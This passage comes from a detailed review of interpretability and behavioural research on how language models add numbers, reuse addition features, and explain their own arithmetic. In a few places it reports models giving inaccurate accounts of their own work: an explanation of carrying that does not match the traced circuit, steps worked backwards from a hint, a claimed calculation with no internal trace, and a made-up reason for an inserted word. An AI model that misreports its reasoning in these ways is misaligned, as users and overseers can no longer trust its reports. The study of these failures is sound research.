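The positions of the first error often matched this formula closely, especially for Gemma 3. Several models were less likely to fail at the last borderline carry than the formula predicts, which fits their generally higher accuracy on the final digits.

This is a weak test for an accurate model. If p is 1%, the formula gives a 1% chance of a first error at the first borderline carry and 0.87% at the fifteenth, so any process that spread errors evenly would fit almost as well. The result suggests that models make each carry decision locally, but they could do so with either a carrying rule or a size estimate for each group of digits.

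*Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) found no clear link between accuracy and the number of carries in a sum. This seems to conflict with these results, but Singh and Strouse counted every carry, including easy ones such as 8+7, while Bie and colleagues' formula depends only on borderline carries.

### How tokens cause misalignment

In the table above, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which group digits in threes, most often misalign digits by three places, while models that read each digit separately most often misalign them by one. Both errors are shifts of exactly one token, probably because attention fetches the neighbouring token instead of the right one.

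The grouping can also make the task harder. GPT-5's tokenizer splits a number into threes from the left and leaves any remaining digits at the end, so 5,555 + 7,777 = 13,332 becomes

555|5 + 777|7 = 133|32

The first token of the answer, 133, covers the ten-thousands to the hundreds, but the first token of each number being added covers the thousands to the tens, so the model can't get 133 by adding the first tokens. GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, so that every token held three digits.

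Singh and Strouse found a more extreme case in an earlier generation of models. When the answer was longer than the numbers being added, the model they examined always got the first three digits right and the fourth, which begins the second token, wrong. Inserting separators so that the digits were grouped in threes from the right improved GPT-4's accuracy. But Bie and colleagues found more misalignment overall in models that use single-digit tokens, so longer tokens are not always worse.

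Misalignment concerns which digits the model adds, not how it adds them, so it doesn't favour any of the proposed addition mechanisms. It does show that in long sums the model must also line up matching groups of digits. This step isn't needed in "36+59=", where each number is one token. The attribution graph freezes attention, so it couldn't explain how a model chooses matching groups in a longer sum.

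A model may also use different methods for numbers of different lengths. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) tested the small open model Gemma-2-2b on adding two numbers of up to nine digits each, and concluded that the model had not learned one general algorithm. Errors on 75-digit sums are therefore weak evidence about a circuit found on two-digit sums, even within the same model.

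*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) also tested addition at different lengths, on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It measured the share of correct answers at each length, which can't distinguish a dropped carry from a misaligned number.

### How far ahead the models look

Baeumel and colleagues used much shorter sums to test their claim that models look only one column ahead for a carry. They tested Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit per token, and Llama-3-8B, which writes three. The prompts were bare sums such as "147 + 255 = ", sometimes with one solved example in front. The models could not write out working before the answer.

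They first sorted three-digit sums by type of carry, with 100 sums of each type. Mistral and Gemma did well when the tens digits alone determined whether there was a carry into the hundreds. Both models did poorly on the first digit when the tens digits added up to 9, whether the ones digits produced a carry (246+155 = 401) or not (256+142 = 398).

The researchers gave Llama-3 sums of six-digit numbers, whose answers it writes as two tokens. It handled sums where the hundreds digits produced a carry directly, as in 111,721 + 111,435. When the carry started in the tens and passed through the hundreds, as in 111,382 + 111,634, its accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply.

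These results are evidence that the models don't reliably work out every carry before they start writing the answer. They don't clearly favour one-column lookahead over a rough size estimate, because the hard sums are also close to the point where a carry begins. The difficult Llama example, 382+634, comes to 1,016, which is just above the carry point of 1,000, while the easy one, 721+435, comes to 1,156.

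Two sums with the same answer could separate the explanations:

| Sum | Hundreds digits | Last three digits of the answer | One-column lookahead | Rough size estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111,382 + 111,613 = 222,995 | 3+6 = 9 | 995 | Has to guess | Hard |
| 111,398 + 111,597 = 222,995 | 3+5 = 8 | 995 | Safe | Hard |

If a model wrote 223 at the start of either answer, Bie and colleagues would count a close carry error. On random long numbers, the digits in just over half of the borderline columns add up to 9 before any carry arrives, as in the first row. In the rest, they add up to 8 or 10, and a one-column lookahead would be safe. Reporting the two groups separately would test the lookahead account on the kind of data Bie and colleagues already have.

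Baeumel and colleagues also compared their predictions with overall accuracy. They had predicted that models adding two numbers would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time. In tests on 5,000 sums, Gemma scored 97.1% without a solved example and 98.0% with one, while Mistral scored 94.6% and 97.5%. The researchers call this an almost exact match.

But three of the four scores are clearly above 95%, the score expected with random digits if Gemma guessed on the ambiguous tenth of sums. If all of its errors came from those sums, Gemma got about 71% of them right without an example and 80% with one, compared with 50% for guessing. So Gemma seems to use some information from the ones column, though not reliably.

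The prediction can be extended to longer lists of numbers. When a model adds k numbers, for k up to 10, the carry into a column can be anything from 0 to k − 1. Looking at that column's digits alone is not enough if the last digit of their total is at least 11 − k. For random digits, this happens in (k − 1)/10 of cases, and guessing is wrong half the time. The accuracy on the first digit should then be

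1 − (k − 1)/20

This gives 85% for four numbers and 65% for eight. Baeumel and colleagues calculate 87.8% for four. They found that their predictions tracked the accuracy of Mistral and Gemma from 2 to 11 numbers, although both models did somewhat worse than predicted with 8 or more. This is better evidence for limited lookahead than the two-number scores. A size estimate would probably also get worse with more numbers, but not necessarily at this rate.

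### Errors of exactly 10 and 100

The nearest-number rule and several rival accounts predict errors of exactly 10. Levy and Geva had reported such errors in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024). They gave 5,000 sums of seven numbers, with totals below 1,000, to Llama 3 8B and found that most of its errors were multiples of 10 and 100. Across sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last one.

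GPT-4o was too accurate on short lists, so they gave it longer ones, with 20 numbers according to their main text and 15 according to their appendix. Most of its errors were again multiples of 10. When they used numbers with more digits instead of longer lists, some errors were also multiples of 100 and 1,000.

Levy and Geva say that when the correct sum is 833, models are more likely to answer 823 or 633 than 831 or 834. They argue that a model that added the numbers as quantities would instead make errors close to the right answer. This error pattern is good evidence against the idea that models rely on an estimate alone. It is consistent with Anthropic's account, because a separate last-digit pathway would still produce the final 3 when the estimate was wrong.

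An answer such as 633 is harder to explain with the two-pathway account. The estimate would have to be about 200 too low, and an estimate that poor should produce 623 or 643 about as often as 633. Errors of exactly 100 or 200 would favour a separate circuit for each digit if they are much more common than errors of 90, 110, 190 or 210. The 80% figure is less informative, because an error of 10 usually changes only one digit under either account.

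In another test, Llama 3 8B had to pick the larger of two numbers that differed in one digit. It was wrong 6% of the time when the ones digit differed, 3% when the tens digit did and 8% when the hundreds digit did. A model comparing rough sizes should make the fewest errors when the hundreds digit differs, so this result also suggests that the model represents each digit separately. But the test involved no addition, and a model could use different methods to compare numbers and to add them.

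Sums of seven or more numbers are a poor test of the circuit for 36+59, because Anthropic's diagram has no parts for combining more than two last digits.

### Tests of Claude 3.5 Haiku

Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have published a test of Claude 3.5 Haiku on plain addition. The closest is *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, a post by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He published it in December 2025, a few days after Anthropic announced the model's retirement.

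Greenblatt wanted to know how well models do mathematics without written reasoning. One of his datasets had 3,000 expressions, such as

(77 - -56) - (-65 - (((-35 * 23) // 30) * -68))

where // means division rounded down to a whole number. Each expression had five to seven operations on integers from −99 to 99. He showed the model ten solved examples, told it to answer immediately and began its reply with "Answer:". The result confirms that outsiders could make Claude 3.5 Haiku answer without working, as a direct test of its addition would require.

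Claude 3.5 Haiku got 9.5% of the expressions right, compared with 46.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. Greenblatt also tried repeating the problem, which gives a model more tokens to compute over before it answers. With ten repeats, Opus 4.5's score rose to 60.4%, but Claude 3.5 Haiku's reached only 10.0%, and its best score at any number of repeats was 10.7%.

The low score doesn't conflict with the model's perfect record on two-digit sums, because the expressions mix addition with subtraction, multiplication and division, and one mistake anywhere usually makes the final answer wrong. Greenblatt's tables give scores but don't list the wrong answers, so they can't show whether Claude 3.5 Haiku tends to miss by 10, drop borderline carries or make some other kind of error, and they don't support one account of how it adds over another.

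The LessWrong post *does 1025 modulo 57 equal 59* gives evidence closer to what the addition claims need, but for a different model and task. It asked GPT-4.1 for the remainder when dividing each number from 970 to 1,025 by 57, told it to answer with only the number, and used the API to get the probabilities of possible answers. For 1,025, GPT-4.1 gave 59 a probability of 53% and 58 a probability of 46%. The right answer is 56, which is the largest possible remainder when dividing by 57. For the other numbers, the most likely answer was usually right or within 3.

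The author likens this to Anthropic's two paths. The answers do look like size estimates without a reliable last digit. That makes sense for remainders, because the last digit of 1,025 doesn't determine the last digit of the remainder unless the model also knows how many times 57 goes into 1,025. The post therefore supports the idea that a model can estimate a result closely without writing out the steps, but it can't show that GPT-4.1 combines such an estimate with a last digit when it adds.

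Claude Haiku 4.5, the recommended replacement, can reject correct sums, which could mislead anyone who tests its addition. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), which traces odd behaviour in models to their training data, reports that when asked "Is 5+8=13?", the model replies that this is incorrect and that the correct answer is 5+8=13. It rejected most small sums in this way, except mainly where the two numbers were equal or the first was twice the second. On a grid of sums these exceptions form lines like the stripes on an operand plot, but the model gives the right total even when it rejects a sum. The fault is in how it judges sums proposed by someone else, so asking it to complete sums is a better test of its addition than asking it to check them.

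## Are the same addition features used outside arithmetic?

In all the error studies described so far, it was obvious that the model had to add, usually because of a plus sign. Lindsey and colleagues looked through ordinary text in which the _6 + _9 feature from the 36+59 circuit is active, and found passages that never mention addition. In these passages, the next number often should end in 5 because getting it requires adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They don't say how often this happens, but they published three examples and tested one of them with an intervention.

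### Where the 6 and the 9 come from

| Text | Ends in 6 | Ends in 9 | Next number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of astronomical observations | Start at minute 6 | Duration of about 39 minutes | 45, the minute when the observation ends |
| Table of monthly costs | 26 thousand dollars | Rise of about 9 thousand | 35 thousand |
| Citation of the journal *Polymer* | Volume 36 | 1959, the year before the journal's founding | 1995 |

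Each row of the astronomical table gives an observation's start and end times. The model has to infer the duration from earlier rows, where durations rise slowly to 38.74 minutes. The last observation starts 6.45 minutes past the hour, so it should end just after minute 45. Adding only the whole minutes, 6 and 38, would give 44, so _6 + _9 fits only if the model treats the duration as about 39.

An earlier row also starts at minute 6, but it lasts 37.90 minutes and ends at minute 44. A feature that responded only to the 6 should be equally active in both rows. Lindsey and colleagues report that the _6 + _9 feature is most active where the model predicts the 45, which suggests it also depends on the duration.

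The cost example is less clear. Lindsey and colleagues describe the column as rising by $8,970, from $26,880 to $35,820, but the actual rise is $8,940. They don't say which digits the feature responds to, but the most likely reading is that the model adds about 9 thousand to 26 thousand to predict the 35. It could also get 35 without adding, because costs in the first rows are exactly 30% of revenue, and 30% of the latest revenue figure is $35,880.

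The citation gives the volume number, 36, but the model has to supply the journal's founding year. *Polymer* was founded in 1960 and volume 1 appeared that year, so the year of any volume is 1959 plus its number. The attribution graph for this citation contains five features from the simple sums. They combine with two other groups of features, one for journals founded around 1960 and one for journals founded in years ending in 0. The second group may play the same role as "ends in 9" in 36+59.

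Apart from the century, 1959+36 is the same sum as 36+59. The example therefore shows the model using its addition features in a new context, but not on new numbers.

### Changing 1995 to 1998

Lindsey and colleagues tested whether the _6 + _9 feature affects the predicted year, since it could be active without doing so. The model could, for instance, repeat the year from another 1995 citation in the passage. Suppressing the feature had only a weak direct effect on the output, but it also weakened the later sum and output features, and the combined effect was strong enough to change the prediction.

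Anthropic's researchers then replaced the _6 + _9 feature with _9 + _9, the lookup-table feature for two numbers ending in 9. Since 9 + 9 is 18, the last digit of the model's prediction should change from 5 to 8, and the model did predict 1998.

This is better evidence than the suppression experiments on 36+59, where the circuit didn't predict which wrong digit would appear. An intervention that only scrambled the last digit would produce an 8 about one time in nine. The new year also stays close to the old one, as expected if the model still has a rough estimate of the year.

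Still, this is one replacement in one citation. The case would be stronger if other replacements also gave the expected years, such as 1994 for _6 + _8 and 1993 for _6 + _7. Like the other experiments, this one held attention fixed, so it tests what happens after the volume number and the journal information have reached the right place. For the astronomical and cost tables, the published evidence shows that the feature is active, but not that it affects the prediction.

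### What tells the model to add?

In all three examples, the model has to detect that addition is appropriate and select the right numbers before the addition features can help. Lindsey and colleagues don't establish how it does this. Their method is poorly suited to finding out, because selecting the numbers probably depends on attention, which the graphs don't explain, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge.

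Research on another task shows what an answer might look like. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) studied how the open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct tracks the distance to a target length. When they asked it for a ten-word sentence ending in "telescope", three attention heads (parts of an attention layer that each move information separately) tracked how much of the sentence was left.

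The model used the same heads when the prompt did not specify a length. Dunefsky and colleagues showed it two random strings of equal length, then a third that it had to end. They found that the model stores the length of the earlier strings at their closing markers. When they replaced the activity at those markers with activity from a prompt with shorter strings, the model predicted a correspondingly shorter third string.

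The astronomical table poses a similar problem, since the model has to infer a duration from earlier rows and apply it to a new one. Dunefsky and two colleagues, including Gurnee, also found that their model compares lengths and positions in the same geometric arrangement that Gurnee and others had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku when it breaks lines of text. But counting towards a length isn't addition, and the equivalent step in the astronomical table hasn't been traced.

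### When the sum is not the answer

A model that always output the result of an addition would fail whenever the sum was only one step in a calculation. To examine this, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the start of a line of Python that checks whether two values are equal. The model correctly continues it with 27.

In the attribution graph, the features for 4+5 push the model towards saying 9, which would be wrong here, but they also feed features that use the 9 in the multiplication, which leads to 27. "Expression type" features, which reflect the kind of calculation in the prompt, favour the second effect. Lindsey and colleagues call the graph "suggestive" of a general strategy in which lookup-table features do the basic calculation and features for the context determine what happens to the result.

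If the push towards the intermediate sum sometimes determines the answer, outsiders should find that sum among the model's wrong answers. For "(47 + 25) * 3", the right answer is 216, the intermediate sum is 72, and multiplying before adding would give 122. A large share of 72s among the wrong answers would fit the account, but it would also fit a model that sometimes skips the multiplication, whatever features it uses to add.

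### Months, weekdays and hours

Researchers can test reuse more directly in open models, where they can copy activity from one task into another. The most thorough example is *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?"

A model could plausibly work out which month comes six months after August in two ways. It could start at August on a circle of months and rotate six steps to February. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reported that Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B represent months and weekdays as points on a circle. Or the model could treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February.

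Feucht and colleagues found the second method. They located the part of the model's activity that holds the result at the last token of the question, then copied it between tasks in both directions:

- **From sums to months.** With activity from "6+8=" copied into a question about months, the model should answer "February". It gave the predicted month about as often as it answers ordinary month questions correctly. For weekdays and hours, the same procedure worked at least 40% of the time.
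- **From months to sums.** With activity from "six months after August" copied into an ordinary addition prompt, the model should answer 14. It gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time. It never answered with a month.

The second experiment distinguishes the two methods because 3 and 15 both correspond to March. They would be the same point on a circle of twelve months, but the copied activity produced different numbers. Even when the model had answered a month question wrongly, the copied activity often produced the correct sum, such as 30 for twenty months after October. The model could apparently add the numbers but not always convert the sum into a month.

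Feucht and colleagues also identified 28 neurons in layer 18 that write the result of ordinary sums. When they set these neurons to zero, accuracy on addition fell from 95% to 24%. All but one of the neurons they found important for months, weekdays or hours were among these 28.

This is stronger evidence of reuse than the *Polymer* citation, because it covers many prompts and the copying works in both directions. But it covers only one much-studied open model, and the questions ask explicitly for a later month, day or hour. Feucht and colleagues didn't test subtraction ("four months before July") and warn that the mechanism may not exist in other models. The neurons they studied also follow repeating patterns in the sum, not particular digit pairs, so the result supports the idea that models reuse their addition machinery but not the idea that this machinery is a lookup table.

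Reuse can also arise when researchers set it up. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, copied a small network trained on six-digit addition into a larger one, then trained the larger network mostly on subtraction. It used the copied circuits for both tasks. This shows that addition circuits can be reused for subtraction, but not that a model trained on ordinary text would reuse them this way.

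### The same sum in digits, words and code

Two other studies tested the same sums in different written formats. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 open models 2,000 problems in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. For each format, they ranked MLP neurons by estimated effect on the answer, then compared the top 1% for each language with the top 1% for digits.

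| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with the neurons for digits |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

The overlap is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. A value of 0.145 means about a quarter of the most important neurons for English are also among the most important for digits. Chance alone would give about 1%. So the models reuse some neurons across formats, but most of the top neurons differ.

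Within each format, the models were more likely to solve a problem when they relied more on the neurons for digits. They almost always failed when they barely used those neurons, and still often failed when they did use them. De Varda and colleagues caution that finding shared neurons doesn't show what procedure those neurons carry out.

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) compared how three Llama models handle arithmetic written as symbols, word problems and Python code. They looked for problems that a model got right in one format and wrong in another, then copied the activity of the neurons shared by the two formats from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the formats share a circuit and that failures come from the state of that circuit.

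The 97% figure does not establish that both formats calculate the answer in the same way. The copied activity comes from the last token in the later half of the model's layers, where a simple probe can already read the answer, so copying it may put a finished answer into the failed run. The figure does show that both formats can use the same neurons to express a result. Naganna and colleagues have other evidence that the calculation is shared, including that the shared neurons tend to follow the same kinds of rule in every format.

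Mamidanna and colleagues found a small set of attention connections that carries the numbers to the last token in direct sums but fails on word problems and code. If this holds more widely, models may add with the same mechanism across these tasks but use different mechanisms to find the numbers, which is the step Anthropic left unexplained.

### A citation test through an API

An outsider could turn the *Polymer* example into an API-only experiment with an invented journal, whose founding year the model can't have memorised. The prompt would list a few citations with a fixed gap between volume and year, then leave the last year blank:

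| Volume | Year |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1963 |
| 11 | 1970 |
| 22 | 1981 |
| 36 | ? |

Each year is 1959 plus the volume number, so the answer is 1995. The prompt would list these as full citations with authors and page numbers, and the model would have to give the year without writing out any reasoning first.

The experimenter should vary the starting year between journals, so that a model that always guesses a typical publication year would do badly. With a starting year of 1952, for example, volume 36 appears in 1988. A control version would shuffle the years among the example citations. This would keep the same numbers but remove the fixed gap between volume and year, so a model that uses the gap should do much worse.

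The model should also complete "1959+36=" as a plain sum. Some models may split 1995 into two tokens, and the plain sum lets the experimenter compare the two contexts with the answer split the same way.

If the model gives the right year for most journals but fails on the shuffled version, it has inferred a rule from the examples and applied it. This wouldn't show that it used _6 + _9, because it could give the same answers with one set of features for sums and another for sequences of dates.

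It also wouldn't show that the model added 36 to 1959. The model could start from the nearest citation, from 1981, and add the 14 volumes since then. The last digits in that sum are 1 and 4, so the relevant lookup-table feature, if there is one, would be _1 + _4. Starting from volume 11 would mean adding 25 to 1970. An experimenter studying a particular digit pair has to choose examples in which these routes involve different pairs, as they do here.

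Errors can reveal more about the method. On the month questions, Llama-3.1-8B got every answer right when the count stayed within the year, but only 55% when it ran past December. Someone with API access could have found this drop. Feucht and colleagues take it as a sign that the model doesn't simply rotate around a circle, where December would be no different from any other month. But a model that recited the months in order might also make more mistakes after December, so showing that Llama was adding required access to its internal activity.

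### Do the same digit pairs fail in both contexts?

A stronger behavioural test would compare errors in plain sums and citations. If a model has learned _6 + _9 badly and uses the same feature for it in both contexts, it should make more last-digit errors on that pair in both. An experimenter could measure the error rate for all 100 pairs of last digits in each context and check whether the same pairs have high error rates.

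But some pairs of numbers may be hard for any mechanism to add. A pair that needs a carry, or that rarely appears in training text, could cause errors in two separate circuits. The circuits' error rates would then rise and fall together even if they shared no features.

Other models can help to rule this out. For each digit pair, the experimenter would calculate

excess = this model's error rate − average error rate of other models

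and do so separately for sums and citations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model fails on 12% of plain sums with a 6 and a 9, while other models fail on 4%. The excess is 8 percentage points. If pairs with a large excess in plain sums also have a large excess in citations, general difficulty is a poor explanation. The other models need similar overall accuracy, because a weaker model would show an excess on every hard pair in both contexts.

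Errors in the citations can also come from the wrong starting year. A model that adds 36 to the journal's founding year, instead of the year before it, would answer 1996 for volume 36 even though it added correctly. Asking about several volumes of the same journal would expose this, since all the answers would be off by the same amount. Such failures don't show whether the circuit is shared, and De Varda and colleagues' results suggest they could be common, because in unfamiliar formats the models often failed without using much of their usual arithmetic circuit.

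With 300 prompts for each of the 100 digit pairs, the test takes 30,000 prompts per context, and a pair's error rate of 10% has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. The test also works only if the model makes mistakes on plain sums, so testing Claude 3.5 Haiku would have required harder sums than Anthropic used, or very heavy sampling.

A clear match between the two sets of errors would suggest that the contexts share something specific to that model. This could be a lookup-table feature or a poor representation of certain digits, which would affect every circuit that uses them. To help distinguish these, the experimenter could check whether 6 and 9 produce more errors together than their separate error rates predict. Even if they do, the model might have seen too few examples of that pair in both contexts and learned it badly in each one separately. Replacing the feature, as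 Lindsey and colleagues did in the *Polymer* citation, avoids this problem because the researchers choose which digit pair to change.

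## Was the model wrong when it said it carried the one?

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer 36+59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked, "Briefly, how did you get that?", it replied that it had added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1 and then added the tens (3+5+1=9).

The researchers wanted to know whether the model could describe its heuristics, and concluded "Apparently not!" They found the same features behind the 95 as in "calc: 36+59=". The follow-up question can't have affected this result, because the model had produced the 95 before the question arrived. The trace shows that the model uses these features when someone asks for the sum in a chat, as well as when it completes a bare sum.

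Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to a difference in how the model learns to explain and how it learns to add. It learns to explain by imitating the explanations in its training text, but it learns to add through backpropagation, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors. Backpropagation can produce methods that no person would describe. Anthropic's post for general readers is more cautious, saying only that the mismatch "may reflect" this difference.

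The caution is justified because the researchers traced how the model produced "95" but not how it produced the words "carried the 1", so they have no graph showing where the explanation came from. They also published only one exchange and didn't report how often the model answers this way.

Another case from the same model makes separate processes more plausible. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that indicate whether it knows the answer to a question, but these can be active when it doesn't. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, perhaps because the model recognised his name.

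### Three ways to read the answer

If Anthropic's circuit is right and the method didn't miss a carrying mechanism, the model's claim about how it produced the 95 was partly false, taken literally. The model did combine the 6 and the 9, although the published circuit uses the result "ends in 5" and not 15. But nothing in the diagram corresponds to the carried 1 or the sum 3+5+1.

The model's explanation could also be a justification of 95 rather than a report of how the model got there. Someone who knows by heart that 25×4 is 100 might still explain it by saying that two 25s make 50 and two 50s make 100. The model's explanation is similar, since its arithmetic is correct and would convince anyone who doubted the answer. This reading requires "I added" to be a conventional way of presenting a calculation, as in a worked solution. Whether the model carried would then be irrelevant, and the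 exchange wouldn't support the claim in Anthropic's post that the model "seems to be unaware" of its strategies. A user who took the words literally would still be misled.

"How did you get that?" is ambiguous. It can mean "what happened inside you?", but in a classroom it usually means "show your working". If the model took it as a request for working, it should answer differently when someone makes clear that they are asking about its internal process. If it still describes carrying however they word the question, ambiguity is a poor explanation for its answer.

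None of these readings treats the answer as an observation by the model of its own computation. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for that:

- **Accuracy:** the description is true.
- **Grounding:** the description would change if the internal state were different.
- **Internality:** the model doesn't work out the description from text it has already produced.
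- **Metacognitive representation:** the model represents the fact that it is in that state, and doesn't merely put the state into words.

Even if Claude 3.5 Haiku really had carried the 1, its explanation would be no evidence that it could detect itself doing so. The conversation already contains 36, 59 and 95, and anyone who knows schoolbook addition can construct the explanation from those numbers.

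### Could the model have carried after all?

Anthropic's graphs omit a good deal, so the model may have carried the one even though they show no carrying feature. The best published evidence against a hidden carry is an experiment in which the researchers suppressed _6 + _9. The answer spread over a range of about 5, but losing a carry should have pushed it into the eighties.

Other researchers have used probes to look for carries. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal activity. In *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), probes on a model adding three-digit numbers detected carries with nearly 100% accuracy by layer 19. Probes for the sum also levelled off near 100% at about that layer.

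A probe would probably find carries in Claude 3.5 Haiku too, even if Anthropic's account is completely right. Of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, 45 produce a carry. A probe that checked whether any of the lookup-table features for those 45 pairs was active would detect every carry from the ones column. The model would contain information about carries without ever adding a carried 1 to the tens.

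To show that a model carries, researchers would have to change the carry and see the answer change accordingly. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tried this on the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, using pairs of sums in which a carry into one column should change only that column's digit. One method learned which part of the model's activity to swap between the two sums. It produced the predicted answer for 1 of 64 pairs at an early stage of training and for 8 of 64 at the final stage. Directly copying activity from one sum to the other failed on all of another 64 pairs.

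These failures show how hard it is to establish that a model uses the carry, even when it contains the carry and researchers have full access to its weights. Olmo may still have a carrying mechanism. Dalton points out that the computation could be spread across the model, or that the interventions could have targeted the wrong place.

### What an outsider could test

An experimenter with only API access can measure how often a model says it carried the one. If it did so in 300 out of 300 fresh conversations, the true rate of other explanations would probably be below 1%. This result couldn't show that the explanation was inaccurate, because that depends on how the model adds.

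Changes to the exchange can still help show where the explanation comes from:

| Change | Most informative result |
|---|---|
| Ask for 32+45, which has no carry | The model still describes carrying |
| Ask how a student got 95 | The model gives the student the same explanation as itself |
| Write 85 as the model's answer, then ask how it got that | The model gives steps that lead to 85 |
| Ask what happened inside the model, not how to add | The model stops describing carrying |
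| Offer several methods, including the two pathways | The model chooses the two pathways for itself but not for a student |

Adding 32+45 requires no carry, so if the model described one, its explanation would clearly be a stock phrase. The model will more likely leave the carry out, but that would show little, because it is obvious from the digits that 2+5 is less than 10.

The student comparison is more useful because the model has no access to a student's thoughts. If it explained its own addition and the student's in the same way, that would suggest it doesn't need access to its own computation to give the explanation. But a model that did carry the one could also give both explanations, so this result wouldn't show that its explanation of its own addition was false.

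If the model gave steps that lead to the wrong answer, 85, that would mean it fits its explanation to whatever answer is on the page. Anthropic saw something like this on a harder problem, where Claude sometimes worked backwards from a hint to find steps that led to it. If the model instead says 85 is a mistake, it may simply have added the numbers again.

Rewording the question tests the ambiguity directly. A model that replies "I can't observe how I got it" has at least distinguished the two meanings of the question. That reply could be a stock phrase too, so it isn't evidence that the model has checked whether it can observe how it got the answer.

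The list of methods should include "I can't tell" and some methods that are probably wrong, such as counting up from 59. The experimenter should shuffle the order, since models can favour an option for its position. Anthropic's account has been public since March 2025, so a model trained on later text could choose the two pathways because it has learned that this is how Claude adds. Claude 3.5 Haiku would have been a much better subject, because it came out five months before the account and couldn't have learned the answer from it.

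No version of these tests can establish grounding, because an outsider can't change how the model adds while keeping the conversation the same. A model's internal activity depends only on the text it receives, so two conversations with identical text produce identical internal activity, whether the model or the experimenter wrote the 95.

Someone with the weights could test whether the model's explanation depends on its computation. While the model works on 36+59, they could replace the _6 + _9 feature with the _9 + _9 feature, keep 95 as the written answer, and ask how it got that. If the explanation changed, it would depend at least partly on the computation. Otherwise, the model would most likely be constructing it from the text.

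### Why written working is a different test

Asking the model to show its working before it answers changes how it gets the answer, because it can then use the carry it has already written down. A report that it carried the one could then be accurate, but it wouldn't show how the model adds when it answers in one word.

Dalton's experiments support this. At the final stage of training, Olmo was 6.2 percentage points more accurate when it wrote out its working than when it gave only the answer, on sums of two, four and six digits where both attempts finished. Dalton also blocked the model's attention to individual statements in its working. At the same stage, blocking statements about carries changed the model's later predictions more than blocking random statements did, so the written carries affected those predictions, though blocking them didn't necessarily make the predictions worse.

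Written steps can also be invented. In Anthropic's examples, when Claude worked out a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, it had features for the intermediate step of computing the square root of 64. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of one. An experimenter therefore can't assume that written steps reflect the model's computation, though they sometimes do.

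### What models can report about themselves

A model's architecture doesn't prevent it from reporting on its own processing, though the carrying exchange might suggest otherwise. *Latent Introspection* (2026) argues that a model stores internal activity from earlier tokens and can use it at later ones. The activity that produced the 95 was still available when Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its answer.

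Lindsey tested whether models use such activity. He added the pattern for a concept, such as "dust", to a model's internal activity and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time, and it raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a version that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals named injected concepts significantly more often than it raised false alarms.

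In another experiment, closer to the question "how did you get that?", Lindsey put an unrelated word into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Models typically called it an accident. When he also added the word's pattern to the model's activity before the reply, Opus 4.1 was more likely to accept the word as intended, and it then made up a reason for having chosen it. The model was using its earlier activity to judge whether the word was its own. A model could similarly make up an explanation of its addition if it can detect that it computed 95 but not how.

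These results have drawn objections. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites Vogel's replication on the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, in which the model's tendency to report an injection depended largely on how the prompt framed the question. It also cites Lederman and Mahowald's work on whether models merely notice that the text looks unusual given the altered activity. Lindsey himself warns that injection puts a model in an unnatural state.

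Detecting a concept is also much simpler than describing a procedure. Lindsey's review mentions a more relevant test, in which Laine and colleagues asked models which of two equally applicable rules they would use in a given scenario. Every model did only slightly better than chance. Schoolbook carrying and the two-pathway method likewise give the same answer, so this result gives little reason to trust a model's account of which one it used.

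*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, suggests why some computations might be hard to report. The researchers looked for patterns that generally make a model more likely to produce a particular word, now or later. These patterns account for at most 10% of the variation in a model's activity, but they have a large influence on what it reports. In one experiment, a model thought of something from a category, such as a sport, and then named it. The researchers tried to change its answer by swapping one concept's representation for another's. When they swapped only the part made up of these patterns, the new concept was among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the rest.

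They also found that a model can use a number without having it in this reportable form. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage, it broke the lines at about the right width, but no character count appeared among the verbalizable patterns. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, the count did appear and the model answered 46. Swapping the patterns for counts in the forties with those for the sixties changed the answer to 65 but did not affect where the model broke lines.

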